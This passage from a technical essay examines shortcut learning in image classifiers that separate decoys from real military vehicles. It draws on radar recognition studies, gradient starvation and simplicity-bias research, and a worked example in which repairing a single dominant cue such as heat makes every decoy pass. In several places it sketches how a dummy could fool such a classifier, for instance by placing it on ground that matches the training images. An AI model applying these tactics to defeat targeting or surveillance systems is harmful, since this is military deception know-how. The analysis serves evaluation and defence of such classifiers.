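| MSTAR | 10.0 | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 79.2 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 2.5 | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 67.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |

*Accuracy in percent, as Shaya measured it. The MSTAR figure for the square alone uses a 64-pixel square and the figures with the vehicle hidden use a 96-pixel one.*

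Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of images teaches a network a lot about ground texture, but did not test this. The comparison covers only one radar-pretrained model with one set of training choices. SARATR-X did worse than ConvNeXt on new scenes, but better in the official benchmark for the same data. It is therefore unclear which model handles a change of scene better, though neither handles it well.

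### Viewing angle as a cue

The angle of the radar beam can become a shortcut too. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from two beam angles, but left out 10 of the 40 vehicle types at the second angle. Shaya then tested the networks at the second angle, and repeated the experiment until every type had been left out once.

When trained on images at 15 and 60 degrees, with 10 of the 40 vehicle types missing at 60 degrees, the networks identified 9.0 percent of those 10 types' images at 60 degrees. They identified 22.4 percent when none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, so seeing the other 30 types at the steep angle made recognition of the missing ones worse. The networks mislabeled 89.5 percent of the missing types' images as one of those 30, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya's interpretation is that the networks had learned to treat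 the look of a steep view as a sign of the vehicles they had seen from that angle.

Collections of decoy images are likely to have similar gaps. Suppose a developer has images of real tanks from every angle, but of dummies only from high-flying aircraft. A network could then learn that a shallow view means a real tank, and label every dummy viewed from the side as real. The developer would not notice the problem if the test images had the same gap. Extending the result to decoys is an inference, because Shaya's missing vehicles were not decoys.

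### Earlier evidence and a dispute over heat maps

Shaya writes that Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on the MSTAR radar dataset by using the ground that training and test images shared. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, called this shared background one of the dataset's major flaws. They added that cropping images around the vehicle only partly fixes the problem, because teams crop to different sizes and some ground usually remains.

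The early studies disagree widely on how much each part of the image contributes, largely because they hid parts in different ways. Shaya trained a new network for each kind of masked image, which measures how much information a region holds. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, instead trained one automatic target recognition (ATR) network on whole MSTAR images and blacked out regions only when testing it. This measures how much that network depends on a region, but the black areas also make the images unlike any it has seen, which could lower its score by itself.

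Belloni and colleagues used outlines that separate each vehicle from its shadow and the surrounding ground. Their network scored 98 percent on whole images and 27 percent with the vehicle hidden. Hiding the ground lowered the score almost as much, to 33 percent. Hiding the shadow lowered it to 65 percent, so the network relied least on the shadow.

These averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network identified 99 percent of ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles from the vehicle alone. It identified 70 percent of BTR-70 personnel carriers from the ground alone, but only 5 percent once the ground was hidden. It identified 80 percent of D7 bulldozers from the shadow alone. It also identified 97 percent of ZIL trucks from the ground alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" whenever it is unsure, in which case the high score would not be evidence that it relied on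 the ground. A masking control on a decoy classifier could mislead in the same way, because a model that labels every unclear image as a decoy would appear to recognise decoys even with the object blacked out.

Shadow results vary most between methods. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing, in 2018, reached 77.0 percent on MSTAR with only the shadow visible and 97.2 percent with only the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues got 16 percent from the shadow alone. The results probably differ because Heiligers and Huizing trained a network on shadows, while Belloni and colleagues trained theirs on whole images and then tested it on shadows against a black background. A shadow contains a lot of information about which vehicle cast it, even if a given network makes little use of it.

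A shadow, unlike the ground, depends on the vehicle's height and outline, so a network can reasonably use it to identify the vehicle's type. But a solid dummy can cast nearly the same shadow, so a network could identify the type correctly and still mistake the dummy for a real vehicle.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to put a single number on each region's contribution. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. The three team members here are the vehicle, the shadow and the ground, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle. The value of region i is

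φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (2 − |S|)! / 3! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every combination of the other two regions, including none, |S| is the number of regions in it, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. This equals the average rise in the score when region i appears, over all the orders in which someone could reveal the three regions. Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with faint noise, because a black patch would look like a radar shadow.

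Across the eight networks tested, the ground's share of the total ranged from 27 percent in AM-CNN to 50 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a smaller relative of the network Shaya used. In four of the eight, the ground counted for more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy on MSTAR, at 98.2 percent, so choosing a network by that score would have selected the one that relied most on the ground.

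Li and colleagues also identified one property behind this, the ratio of each vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground around it. Each vehicle type had a characteristic ratio that was nearly the same in training and testing. When they rescaled the ground at random so that all types had ratios within the same narrow range, the ground's contribution fell, but networks with many parameters still used its texture. This is the closest documented case to the tank story, since a difference in brightness partly separated the classes. The cue is less absurd than the weather, though, because the ratio also depends on how strongly the vehicle itself reflects radar.

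*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), by contrast, concludes that a network trained on MSTAR used only the vehicle, not the ground. Its evidence includes heat maps from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. Heiligers and Huizing had also used Grad-CAM, and according to Shaya, they found that their network relied on the ground for 6 of the 10 vehicles.

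Both findings may be correct for the networks concerned. Shaya's controls show that a network can reach 73 percent accuracy on MSTAR from the ground alone and 98.5 percent from the square around the vehicle, so it can score well with either. Li's results show how much the balance between the two varies from one network to another. A heat map shows where influence is concentrated but does not measure how much accuracy the network would lose if that region changed.

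Changing the ground while leaving the vehicle intact avoids most of these difficulties. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues replaced the ground in MSTAR test images with other ground, and that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. Together with the change of scene in ATRNet-STAR, this is the most convincing evidence that networks trained on whole images use the background. Swapping the ground can leave unnatural edges around the vehicle, which may explain part of the drop in Geng's test but not the drop in Shaya's, which used real images.

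### The missing experiment on decoys

To test directly whether a decoy classifier relies on a shortcut cue, researchers could train it on real objects and decoys, then change that cue on the decoys and measure how many it still rejects. Nobody appears to have published such a test for infrared flares, ship decoys or dummy vehicles. Chinese engineers have published several methods for helping missiles tell aircraft from flares, from simple statistical classifiers to neural networks that follow a target over several frames, but none of this work appears to include a test that changes a single cue.

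Even ordinary accuracy scores for classifiers on dummy vehicles are hard to find. Ukraine's defence ministry and ICEYE have given none, and the Finnish experiment tested people, not classifiers.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), the closest recent study, examined defences against uncrewed attack boats that pass as harmless craft. Adversarial patches, printed patterns meant to confuse an image-recognition model, stopped the model from detecting a boat in up to 29 percent of attempts but never made it label the boat as harmless. A physical disguise could get past both the camera check and a radar check for the boat's presence.

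Reifschneider then combined recorded tracks of real ships with simulated attack runs to test whether a boat's movement would reveal an attack. A check on how fast boats were approaching the target flagged 94 to 95 percent of those that were labelled as recreational and headed straight for it from within 4 nautical miles at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. Flagging every boat that either check found suspicious gave false alarms for 4.9 percent of all harmless traffic and 12.3 percent of recreational traffic.

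The study supports the idea that changing an object's appearance can defeat a recognition system that depends on appearance. But it tested hostile boats that imitate something harmless, whereas a decoy is harmless and imitates a threat. A hostile boat also eventually has to approach its target, which exposes it. A dummy tank has no such task, so its movements offer fewer clues. The attack runs were simulated, and the model classified types of vessel and had no decoy class.

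Belloni and colleagues unintentionally tested something close to decoys. Besides MSTAR, they used radar images of models 1.5 to 1.7 metres long of a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle, mostly hard plastic with metal tracks. Their network told the three apart 92 percent of the time, even though the test images had different laboratory backgrounds from the training images. It relied on the top of the vehicle less consistently than the MSTAR network did. The team suggests this may be partly because the models' turrets are plastic while real ones are metal, though the radar's viewing angle and the turrets' round shape could also explain it. They did not mix models with real vehicles, so the results don't show whether a network could tell the two apart. They do show that a network can recognise the type of vehicle from a copy made mostly of plastic instead of metal.

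### What the vehicle results imply about decoys

Results on vehicle types give fairly good support to the prediction that a decoy classifier will probably learn something about the places if its pictures of decoys come from one place and its pictures of real equipment from another. Decoys may make the problem worse. A network needs ten distinguishable patches of ground to sort ten MSTAR vehicles by their surroundings, but a decoy classifier has only two classes, so one consistent difference between the collections is enough. Decoys also copy the shape of real equipment, which leaves the network fewer differences on the object itself.

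If a classifier relied on the background, soldiers could get a dummy tank accepted as real by moving it onto ground like that in the pictures of real tanks, without changing the dummy. A real tank parked on ground like that in the decoy pictures might be rejected. The developer could check for this shortcut before deployment by hiding the object in every image and retraining the classifier. With equal numbers of real objects and decoys, a score well above the 50 percent expected from guessing would mean that the classifier could tell them apart from the surroundings alone.

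The vehicle results are much weaker evidence about seams, heat or surface texture. The masking studies hid whole regions of an image, whereas a cue repair changes a single property. Li's rescaling of the ground is closer to a repair because it changed one property at a time, but that property belonged partly to the background. None of these studies shows how far a decoy classifier's rejection rate would fall if a cold dummy were made warm.

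The percentages come from radar images, mostly of vehicles on open ground, and would be different for a thermal camera on a small drone. Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the networks. ATRNet-STAR's new scenes differed from the old ones because of where the vehicles happened to stand, and that was enough to turn a helpful cue into a harmful one. An opponent who changed the scene deliberately could presumably do at least as much damage, but only if he knew or guessed which cue the model used.

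## Why does training favour one cue over others?

The cue a classifier uses depends on its training pictures and on how training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the answer. A small or one-sided set of decoy pictures can make an accidental cue look perfectly reliable. Training then tends to settle on the strongest or simplest cue that works, leaving the others only partly learned. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on artificial data and everyday photographs, so applying them to decoys is an inference.

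### Counting designs instead of pictures

For any property that a decoy's design fixes, the sample size is the number of designs, however many photographs there are of each. A thousand photographs of one inflatable tank can show how it looks from every side, in all weather and at dusk, but they give only one example of a maker's decision about whether to fit a heater.

If 70 percent of decoy designs share a flaw, such as a uniformly cold hull, the probability that k independently chosen designs all have it is 0.7^k, which is 34 percent for three designs, 17 percent for five and 3 percent for ten. When all the training designs have the flaw, the rule "cold means decoy" catches every decoy in the training set but misses the 30 percent of designs in the field that lack it.

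If each of 20 possible flaws appeared independently in 70 percent of decoy designs, three designs would share about seven flaws and would almost certainly share at least one. With ten designs, the chance of sharing at least one falls to 44 percent. A flaw becomes a perfect shortcut only if no real vehicle in the training set shows it, so varied pictures of real equipment also help.

If a developer finds a flaw in all three of his designs, he can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least 37 percent of all designs have it. Finding it in ten out of ten designs would raise that figure to 74 percent. More pictures of the same designs would not change either number.

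Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of pictures, m is the number of pictures of each design, and ρ is how closely pictures of one design match on a given property. For 3,000 pictures of three designs and a property that never varies within a design, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 3. For a property that varies freely between pictures, such as viewing angle, ρ is near 0 and the effective sample size is close to 3,000. Designs that one factory made, or that one maker copied from another, are not independent, so they add less than the same number of independent designs would.

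The same argument applies to sites. A thousand decoy pictures from one training ground still sample only one site, and the soil there may happen to distinguish the decoys. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such a correlation sampling-induced, because it comes from how someone collected the data. Its example is a set of bird photographs in which only the waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. World-induced correlations also exist outside the data set, such as waterbirds appearing more often on water.

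Collecting pictures from more places weakens a correlation caused by sampling, but a correlation that exists in the world survives even perfect sampling. Geirhos and colleagues warn that making a data set larger by several orders of magnitude does not remove shortcut opportunities, and that large real-world sets usually contain many. With decoys, the opponent also controls part of the world that the developer samples, so most decoys may be cold this year and warm the next.

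The survey also reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant cue is noisier than the accidental one. Decoy data could easily have this problem, because engine heat and shadows appear in only some pictures while the training ground is in every one.

### How a strong cue uses up the error

Even when several cues separate the classes, a classifier does not learn them equally during training. The simplest case is a classifier that computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the reading of one cue and each w is its weight. It then converts the score into a probability that the object is real, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The label y is 1 for real equipment and 0 for a decoy. The logistic loss, a standard measure of error, is −log p for a real object and −log(1 − p) for a decoy.

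The slope of this loss with respect to z is p − y, and z changes by x_j for each unit of change in w_j. Multiplying the two gives the slope for that weight. Training moves the weight against the slope, so each step changes w_j in proportion to

the average over all pictures of (y − p) · x_j.

The factor (y − p) is the classifier's error on a picture, and it appears in the update to every cue's weight. Once one cue has made the predictions nearly right, the error is close to zero and all the other weights almost stop changing.

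Suppose two cues both separate the training pictures perfectly. Heat is +3 on every real vehicle and −3 on every decoy, while edge sharpness is +1 and −1. The weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 everywhere and the error is 0.5 in size. With a step size of 1, the first step sets the heat weight to 1.5 and the edge weight to 0.5. A real vehicle then scores 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, which gives p = 0.993. The error drops to 0.007, so the next step raises the edge weight by only 0.007.

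Without the heat cue, the edge weight would also reach 0.5 after one step. But the score would be only 0.5 and the error still 0.38, so the second step would be 56 times larger than with heat. After ten steps, the edge weight is 2.26 when trained alone and 0.55 when trained with heat.

More training does not correct the imbalance in this example, because the heat weight always changes three times as much as the edge weight. Heat readings are also three times as large, so heat supplies nine-tenths of every score. A dummy with sagging edges and a repaired heat signature would therefore score as real.

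A deep network must build its cues from pixels in its earlier layers, but the rule is similar. The change in any weight is an average of (y − p) times that weight's effect on the score. A cue that takes several layers to extract has little effect on the score early in training, and an easier cue may remove most of the error before those layers form.

### When the weaker cue recovers

If no weighted combination of the cues separates the training pictures perfectly, the linear classifier's error cannot shrink to zero. Training converges only when the average of (y − p) · x_j is zero for every cue, at which point changing any cue's weight would not reduce the loss further. If no cue duplicates a combination of the others, the loss has a single lowest point, so the classifier reaches the same weights whichever cue it learned first.

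Suppose heat points to the right class in 90 percent of pictures and edges do in 80 percent, their mistakes are independent within each class, and both cues read +1 or −1. With enough pictures, the heat weight converges to ln 9 = 2.20 and the edge weight to ln 4 = 1.39. Tripling the heat readings would cut the heat weight to 0.73 and leave every prediction the same. In this case, the size of a cue's readings affects how fast the classifier learns the cue, but not the cue's final influence.

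Decoy classifiers probably seldom benefit from this. A training set with three decoy designs is likely to contain a flaw that perfectly separates decoys from real objects. Stopping early, or adding the usual penalty on large weights, also keeps the weaker cue from reaching its full weight. And large networks can fit even randomly labelled data, so they can often drive the training error to near zero on pictures that no simple cue separates.

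### Experiments on gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. The paper analyses a small network trained on data in which every example of a class has one feature and only some examples have a second, equally reliable one. If a tenth of the examples have the second feature and training continues until the network is 99.99 percent confident, the network is at most 72 percent confident about an example with only the second feature. For decoys, the second feature could be seams that are visible only in the few close-up pictures.

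The team also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2 percent of untouched ones right, worse than chance, even though the training pictures still contained whiskers, ears and outlines. The experiment deliberately recreated the brightness difference in the tank legend.

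Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both directions and learned a curved boundary. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, it used only the horizontal direction. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not change this.

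A further experiment used handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 percent of training pictures, but in only 10 percent of test pictures. After ordinary training, the network scored 23.7 percent on the test pictures. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming very confident on one cue, raised accuracy to 68.4 percent. The team found that this network had still learned colour, but also the digits' shapes.

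That result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape was right at most 75 percent of the time and colour was the better cue during training. They also tuned the penalty on the test pictures, as they acknowledge. The crescents are a cleaner demonstration because the two directions differed only in how easily the network could use them.

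### Simple cues and easily extracted cues

Strength is only one reason a network favours a cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied cues that differ in simplicity. They defined a cue as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. They built pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a small colour photograph below. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck.

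Four widely used network designs reached 100 percent accuracy on 10,000 test pictures. To find out whether the networks used the digit half or the photograph half of each picture, Shah and colleagues randomly swapped one half between pictures. Swapping the photographs did not change accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced the networks to guessing. The photographs alone were nearly enough to classify the pictures, since one of the networks scored 95.4 percent when trained only on the photographs of cars and trucks.

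A second experiment made the simple cue less accurate than the others. In artificial data with 50 inputs, one simple input predicted the label 95 percent of the time. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but only with a six-piece boundary. Networks trained on all the inputs scored about 95 percent, and fell to guessing when the researchers scrambled the simple input. Without that input, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100 percent. Searching over learning rates and other settings did not change the outcome.

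For decoys, average hull temperature resembles the simple input, and the exact pattern of joints between armour plates resembles a complex one. But the artificial data exaggerate the contrast, because each cue was either very simple or quite intricate, while cues in a real image overlap and partly depend on each other.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that such experiments can mix up. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They generated data with two cues. The main cue was right 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut was less reliable but had an amplified signal. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

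With enough amplification, networks preferred the less reliable cue, and deeper networks preferred it more strongly. Linear models showed almost no such bias, which fits the convergence argument above because no combination of cues could separate the two classes perfectly.

One theory of two-layer networks predicts that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ is the z-score corresponding to its predictivity (1.28 for a cue that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70 percent). A 70 percent cue would therefore outweigh a 90 percent cue if it were more than about 2.4 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

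In images, size is one thing that makes a cue more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, with the colour of each indicating the class. When they made the circle larger, ResNet-18, a common network, relied on its colour even when that was the less reliable guide. They found something similar in photographs of birds on land or water, where shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour improved recognition of birds in unusual surroundings.

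A decoy's seams have very little area. The side of a tank 7 metres long and 2.5 metres high covers 350 times as much of the image as a 2-centimetre-wide seam running from top to bottom. Hull temperature, paint and ground are therefore much more available than seams. This may also help to explain the radar results on vehicle backgrounds, though those networks differed from ResNet-18 in many other ways.

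### What more data and larger models change

Recent work limits the claim that networks always take the simplest cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule that takes L bits to describe, and leaves H bits of uncertainty about each label, costs

L + N · H

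bits for N training examples. When N is small, L dominates and the simple rule is cheaper. As N grows, the more accurate rule wins. With invented numbers, a simple cue might cost 100 bits and leave 0.3 bits per picture, while a complex one costs 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex cue becomes cheaper beyond 4,500 pictures.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits. They trained networks on sets of different sizes and recorded when the networks switched from relying more on one cue to relying more on another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 over a range of settings. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

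The formula also shows that if a flaw separates every training decoy perfectly, more pictures of the same designs would never trigger the switch. The flaw leaves no uncertainty, so H is zero and the complex cue has no advantage per picture to offset its greater complexity. Adding designs that lack the flaw would raise the flaw's H.

Large training sets can also lead networks to rely on cues specific to the source of the pictures. In a second experiment, each picture carried one of many small pixel patterns that depended on its source, and these patterns predicted the training labels better than the digit did. The networks relied on the digit most when trained on an intermediate number of pictures. With more pictures, they shifted to the patterns, which were hard to learn and would not predict the labels of pictures from another source. A decoy classifier trained on very many pictures from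 a few sites could likewise learn to recognise each site.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection, might make complex cues easier to learn, but they did not test this. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measured the preference for simple cues in CLIP, a family of large models trained on images and their captions, as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse image structure to its sensitivity to fine detail. The ratio was 1.59 for one version after further training and 3.18 for another, a vision transformer, so pretraining had not removed the preference for coarse structure.

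When Chang and colleagues strengthened this preference, the models coped better with some kinds of unfamiliar images, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, but weakening it made them more resistant to small pixel changes that an attacker calculates directly from the model. The result is ambiguous for decoys because a heat pattern that survives at long range is coarse structure and may be what a classifier should use, while seams and surface texture are fine detail. The study also did not test whether any coarse cue was a shortcut.

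### Texture against shape

Cue-conflict tests measure which cue a model follows when two cues in an image point to different classes. The best-known example is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and others, 2019), which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A cat with an elephant's skin still looks like a cat to a person, but standard convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, classified it as an elephant. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture is usually a good guide to the object's class.

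Part of this preference for texture may come from the test pictures. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tartaglini and others that used images where the texture also filled the background. As the researchers faded the background texture, pretrained models classified more by shape. This agrees with the finding that a cue has more influence when it covers a larger area.

The usual score is also open to dispute. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, it is the share that match the shape. Suppose a network follows the shape in 10 of 100 pictures, the texture in 30 and neither in 60. It scores 25 percent for shape, because the score leaves out the other 60 pictures. The low score might mean that altering the texture made the shape harder for the network to recognise, and not that the network prefers texture.

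Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured the effect of suppressing shape, texture or colour one at a time, which avoided the forced choice between cues. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of a small part, and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training methods and newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, substantially reduce this reliance. The 2019 result therefore does not establish which cue a current network will use, and a newer model's higher shape score would not by itself show that it recognises whole outlines.

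Burgert and colleagues also found that the preferred cue varies by field. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images relied on colour, and models for remote sensing relied more on texture. A decoy classifier that uses satellite or drone images may therefore rely more on texture than the everyday-photograph results suggest.

A preference for shape would help less with decoys than with cats, because a good dummy copies the real vehicle's shape. Texture can distinguish fabric from armour plate, but if every dummy in the training set came from one factory, the model may learn the texture of that factory's paint instead.

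## Why can repairing one cue defeat a classifier that saw many?

A classifier can measure many cues and still base every decision on one of them. This happens when one cue is so reliable in the training data that it outweighs all the others combined. A decoy with that cue repaired then passes, whatever else is wrong with it.

### An example with three cues

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of real vehicles and decoys, and a classifier checks whether each of three cues looks right for a real vehicle. In this invented example, heat looks right on 98 percent of real vehicles and 2 percent of decoys, surface texture on 90 and 10 percent, and edges on 80 and 20 percent. Within each class, the cues are independent, so knowing whether one looks right doesn't help predict the others.

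A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it looks right on real vehicles than on decoys. The ratios are 49 for heat, 9 for texture and 4 for edges. The odds that an object is real start at 1 to 1. Each cue multiplies the odds by its ratio if it looks right and divides them by its ratio if it looks wrong.

An object with the right heat but the wrong texture and edges has odds of 49 / (9 × 4) = 1.36 of being real, or a 58 percent chance. One with the wrong heat but the right texture and edges has odds of 36 / 49 = 0.73, or 42 percent. Because 49 exceeds 36, heat determines the answer for all eight combinations of the three cues. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data therefore gives the same answers as one that measures heat alone.

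*Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) describes the same condition for committees. The best way to combine independent judges is to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that judge's probability of being right. In a committee of three, a simple majority beats the best member alone if any two members' weights add up to more than the third's. Here heat's weight of 3.89 exceeds the combined 3.58 of texture (2.20) and edges (1.39), so heat should decide alone. A majority vote of the three cues would be right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for heat.

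The condition is sensitive to small differences. If heat were right 97 percent of the time instead of 98, its ratio would be about 32, and texture and edges could outweigh it when both pointed the other way.

Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted linear rules to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport. The rules predicted which of two objects scored higher on some quantity, using measurements reduced to two values each. On average, only 17 percent of the rules had weights in which each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Yet in the median dataset, the highest-weighted cue that differed between two objects gave the same answer as the full rule in 96 percent of comparisons. Decoy classifiers label single objects rather than compare pairs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often one cue dominates in them.

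### What one repair does

If the adversary repairs the heat of every decoy and changes nothing else, the classifier rejects none of the decoys, down from 98 percent. It still accepts 98 percent of real vehicles, so overall accuracy falls from 98 to 49 percent. Texture still looks wrong on 90 percent of the decoys and edges on 80 percent, but neither cue can change the classifier's decision.

How much the operator can recover depends on what the model learned. A model that kept all three weights still scores the repaired decoys lower than most real vehicles. In 72 percent of the repaired decoys (0.9 × 0.8), texture and edges both look wrong, and the model gives those a 58 percent chance of being real. If the operator requires 90 percent confidence before calling an object real, the model rejects all of these. It also rejects real vehicles with the same combination, so false rejections rise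 from 2 to about 4 percent.

| Confidence required | What must look right | Real vehicles rejected | Decoys rejected before repair | Decoys rejected after heat repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Heat | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 90% | Heat and at least one other cue | 4.0% | 99.4% | 72% |
| 97% | Heat and texture | 11.8% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 99.5% | All three | 29.4% | almost 100% | 98% |

*Calculated from the invented rates above, for a model that kept all three weights.*

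The 90 percent threshold is stricter than necessary, since any threshold above 58 percent would reject the same decoys. An operator who considered accepting a decoy twice as bad as rejecting a real vehicle would set the threshold at 67 percent and have this protection before any cue was repaired.

If training stopped once heat had removed nearly all the error, the model may have learned heat alone. It would then give only two scores, 98 percent when heat looks right and 2 percent when it looks wrong. Every decoy with repaired heat scores 98 percent, like almost every real vehicle, so any threshold that rejects these decoys also rejects the real vehicles.

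An accuracy test on data like the training set cannot distinguish the heat-only model from the one with three weights, because at the usual 50 percent threshold both give the same answer for every combination of cues and score 98 percent.

Retraining on texture and edges gives 90 percent accuracy, but one cue again decides every case, because texture's ratio of 9 exceeds the 4 for edges. A decoy maker who repaired texture as well would bring the rejection rate back to zero.

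### Partial repairs, related cues and unequal numbers

If a repair works on only some decoys, a heat-only classifier rejects exactly those whose heat still looks wrong. With half of all decoys repaired, it rejects 49 percent of decoys, and overall accuracy is 73.5 percent. The heat-only rule stops being optimal much earlier, once the share of decoys whose heat looks right rises from 2 percent to more than 2.7 percent. The best classifier would then reject objects whose texture and edges both look wrong. The adversary reaches that point by repairing fewer than one decoy in a hundred, but keeping the heat-only rule loses very little accuracy at first.

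Cues that depend on each other protect a classifier less than the same number of independent cues would. Suppose edges were as reliable as texture, so that both had a ratio of 9. If the two cues were independent, their combined ratio would be 81, enough to outweigh heat, and the classifier would still reject 81 percent of heat-repaired decoys. But if both cues measured the same paint, the second would add no information. Their combined ratio would still be 9, too low to outweigh heat, and the classifier would reject none of the repaired decoys.

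A repair can also affect several cues at once. A change of material might alter an object's texture, temperature and radar echo, and could improve one while spoiling another. The calculation for a single repair can therefore make the defender's position look better or worse than it is.

The proportion of decoys in the training data can change the classifier's rule. With three decoys for every two real vehicles, the starting odds that an object is real are 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 1. An object with only its heat right then has odds of 1.36 × 2/3 = 0.91, so the best classifier rejects it, and repairing the heat cue would leave the rejection rate at 72 percent. Having more real vehicles than decoys makes the classifier more likely to accept an object.

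The proportion of decoys in the field also affects how visible the failure is. If nine out of ten objects are real, a heat-only classifier that accepts every decoy still has an overall accuracy of 88 percent. If nine out of ten are decoys, its accuracy is about 10 percent. Its decoy rejection rate is zero in both cases, so that rate is a better measure of the damage than overall accuracy.

### Deliberate and accidental change

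Weather, a new camera or a different site can also spoil a cue, but an adversary can choose which one. Suppose one of the three cues, chosen at random, looked right on every decoy. The classifier would reject no decoys if that cue were heat and 98 percent if it were texture or edges, for an average of 65 percent. An adversary who knows which cue matters would choose heat, and the classifier would reject none.

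Accidents also tend to affect both classes. Rain that cooled every object would make the heat of real vehicles look wrong too, so the classifier would reject nearly everything. Overall accuracy would fall to about 50 percent, as it does after a repair, but the errors would be rejected vehicles instead of accepted decoys. An operator would probably notice if a classifier suddenly found no vehicles in an area known to hold some, but accepted decoys are harder to notice because the number of reported targets stays plausible.

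The repaired decoy need not look convincing to a person. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network trained to separate classes uses any feature that does so reliably, without learning what a realistic example looks like. A heated dummy with sagging edges and the wrong texture would pass the classifier in the example, although a soldier might immediately recognise it as a fake in a close photograph. A person who reviews every object the classifier accepts may still catch such a decoy if the image is sharp enough and there is time.

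If a cue varies continuously, an adversary can even push it past the value typical of real vehicles. Suppose a classifier adds 1.5 times a heat reading to a texture reading and an edge reading, and accepts any object with a total above zero. Real vehicles typically read +1 on each cue and decoys −1. Raising a decoy's heat to +1 gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the classifier still rejects it. Raising it to +1.5 gives 2.25 − 1 − 1 = +0.25, so the classifier accepts it, even though the decoy is now hotter than a typical real vehicle.

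Lowd and Meek (2005) proved a general version of this in *Adversarial Learning*. If a classifier adds up weighted continuous features, and the effort of changing each one is proportional to the size of the change, then the easiest way to evade it is to alter only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort per unit of change. This holds however many cues the classifier uses, as long as that feature can grow without limit. In practice, physics limits how far an adversary can push a cue.

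### The classifier and the adversary as players

The formal theory began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for altering the classifier's inputs. They distinguish this from ordinary drift in the data because the adversary's changes depend on the classifier. Methods that only track drift do not account for this dependence.

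Their classifier, naive Bayes, adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, as in the three-cue example. For each object that the classifier would catch, the adversary solves this problem:

minimise the total cost Σ Wᵢ of the changes, subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap

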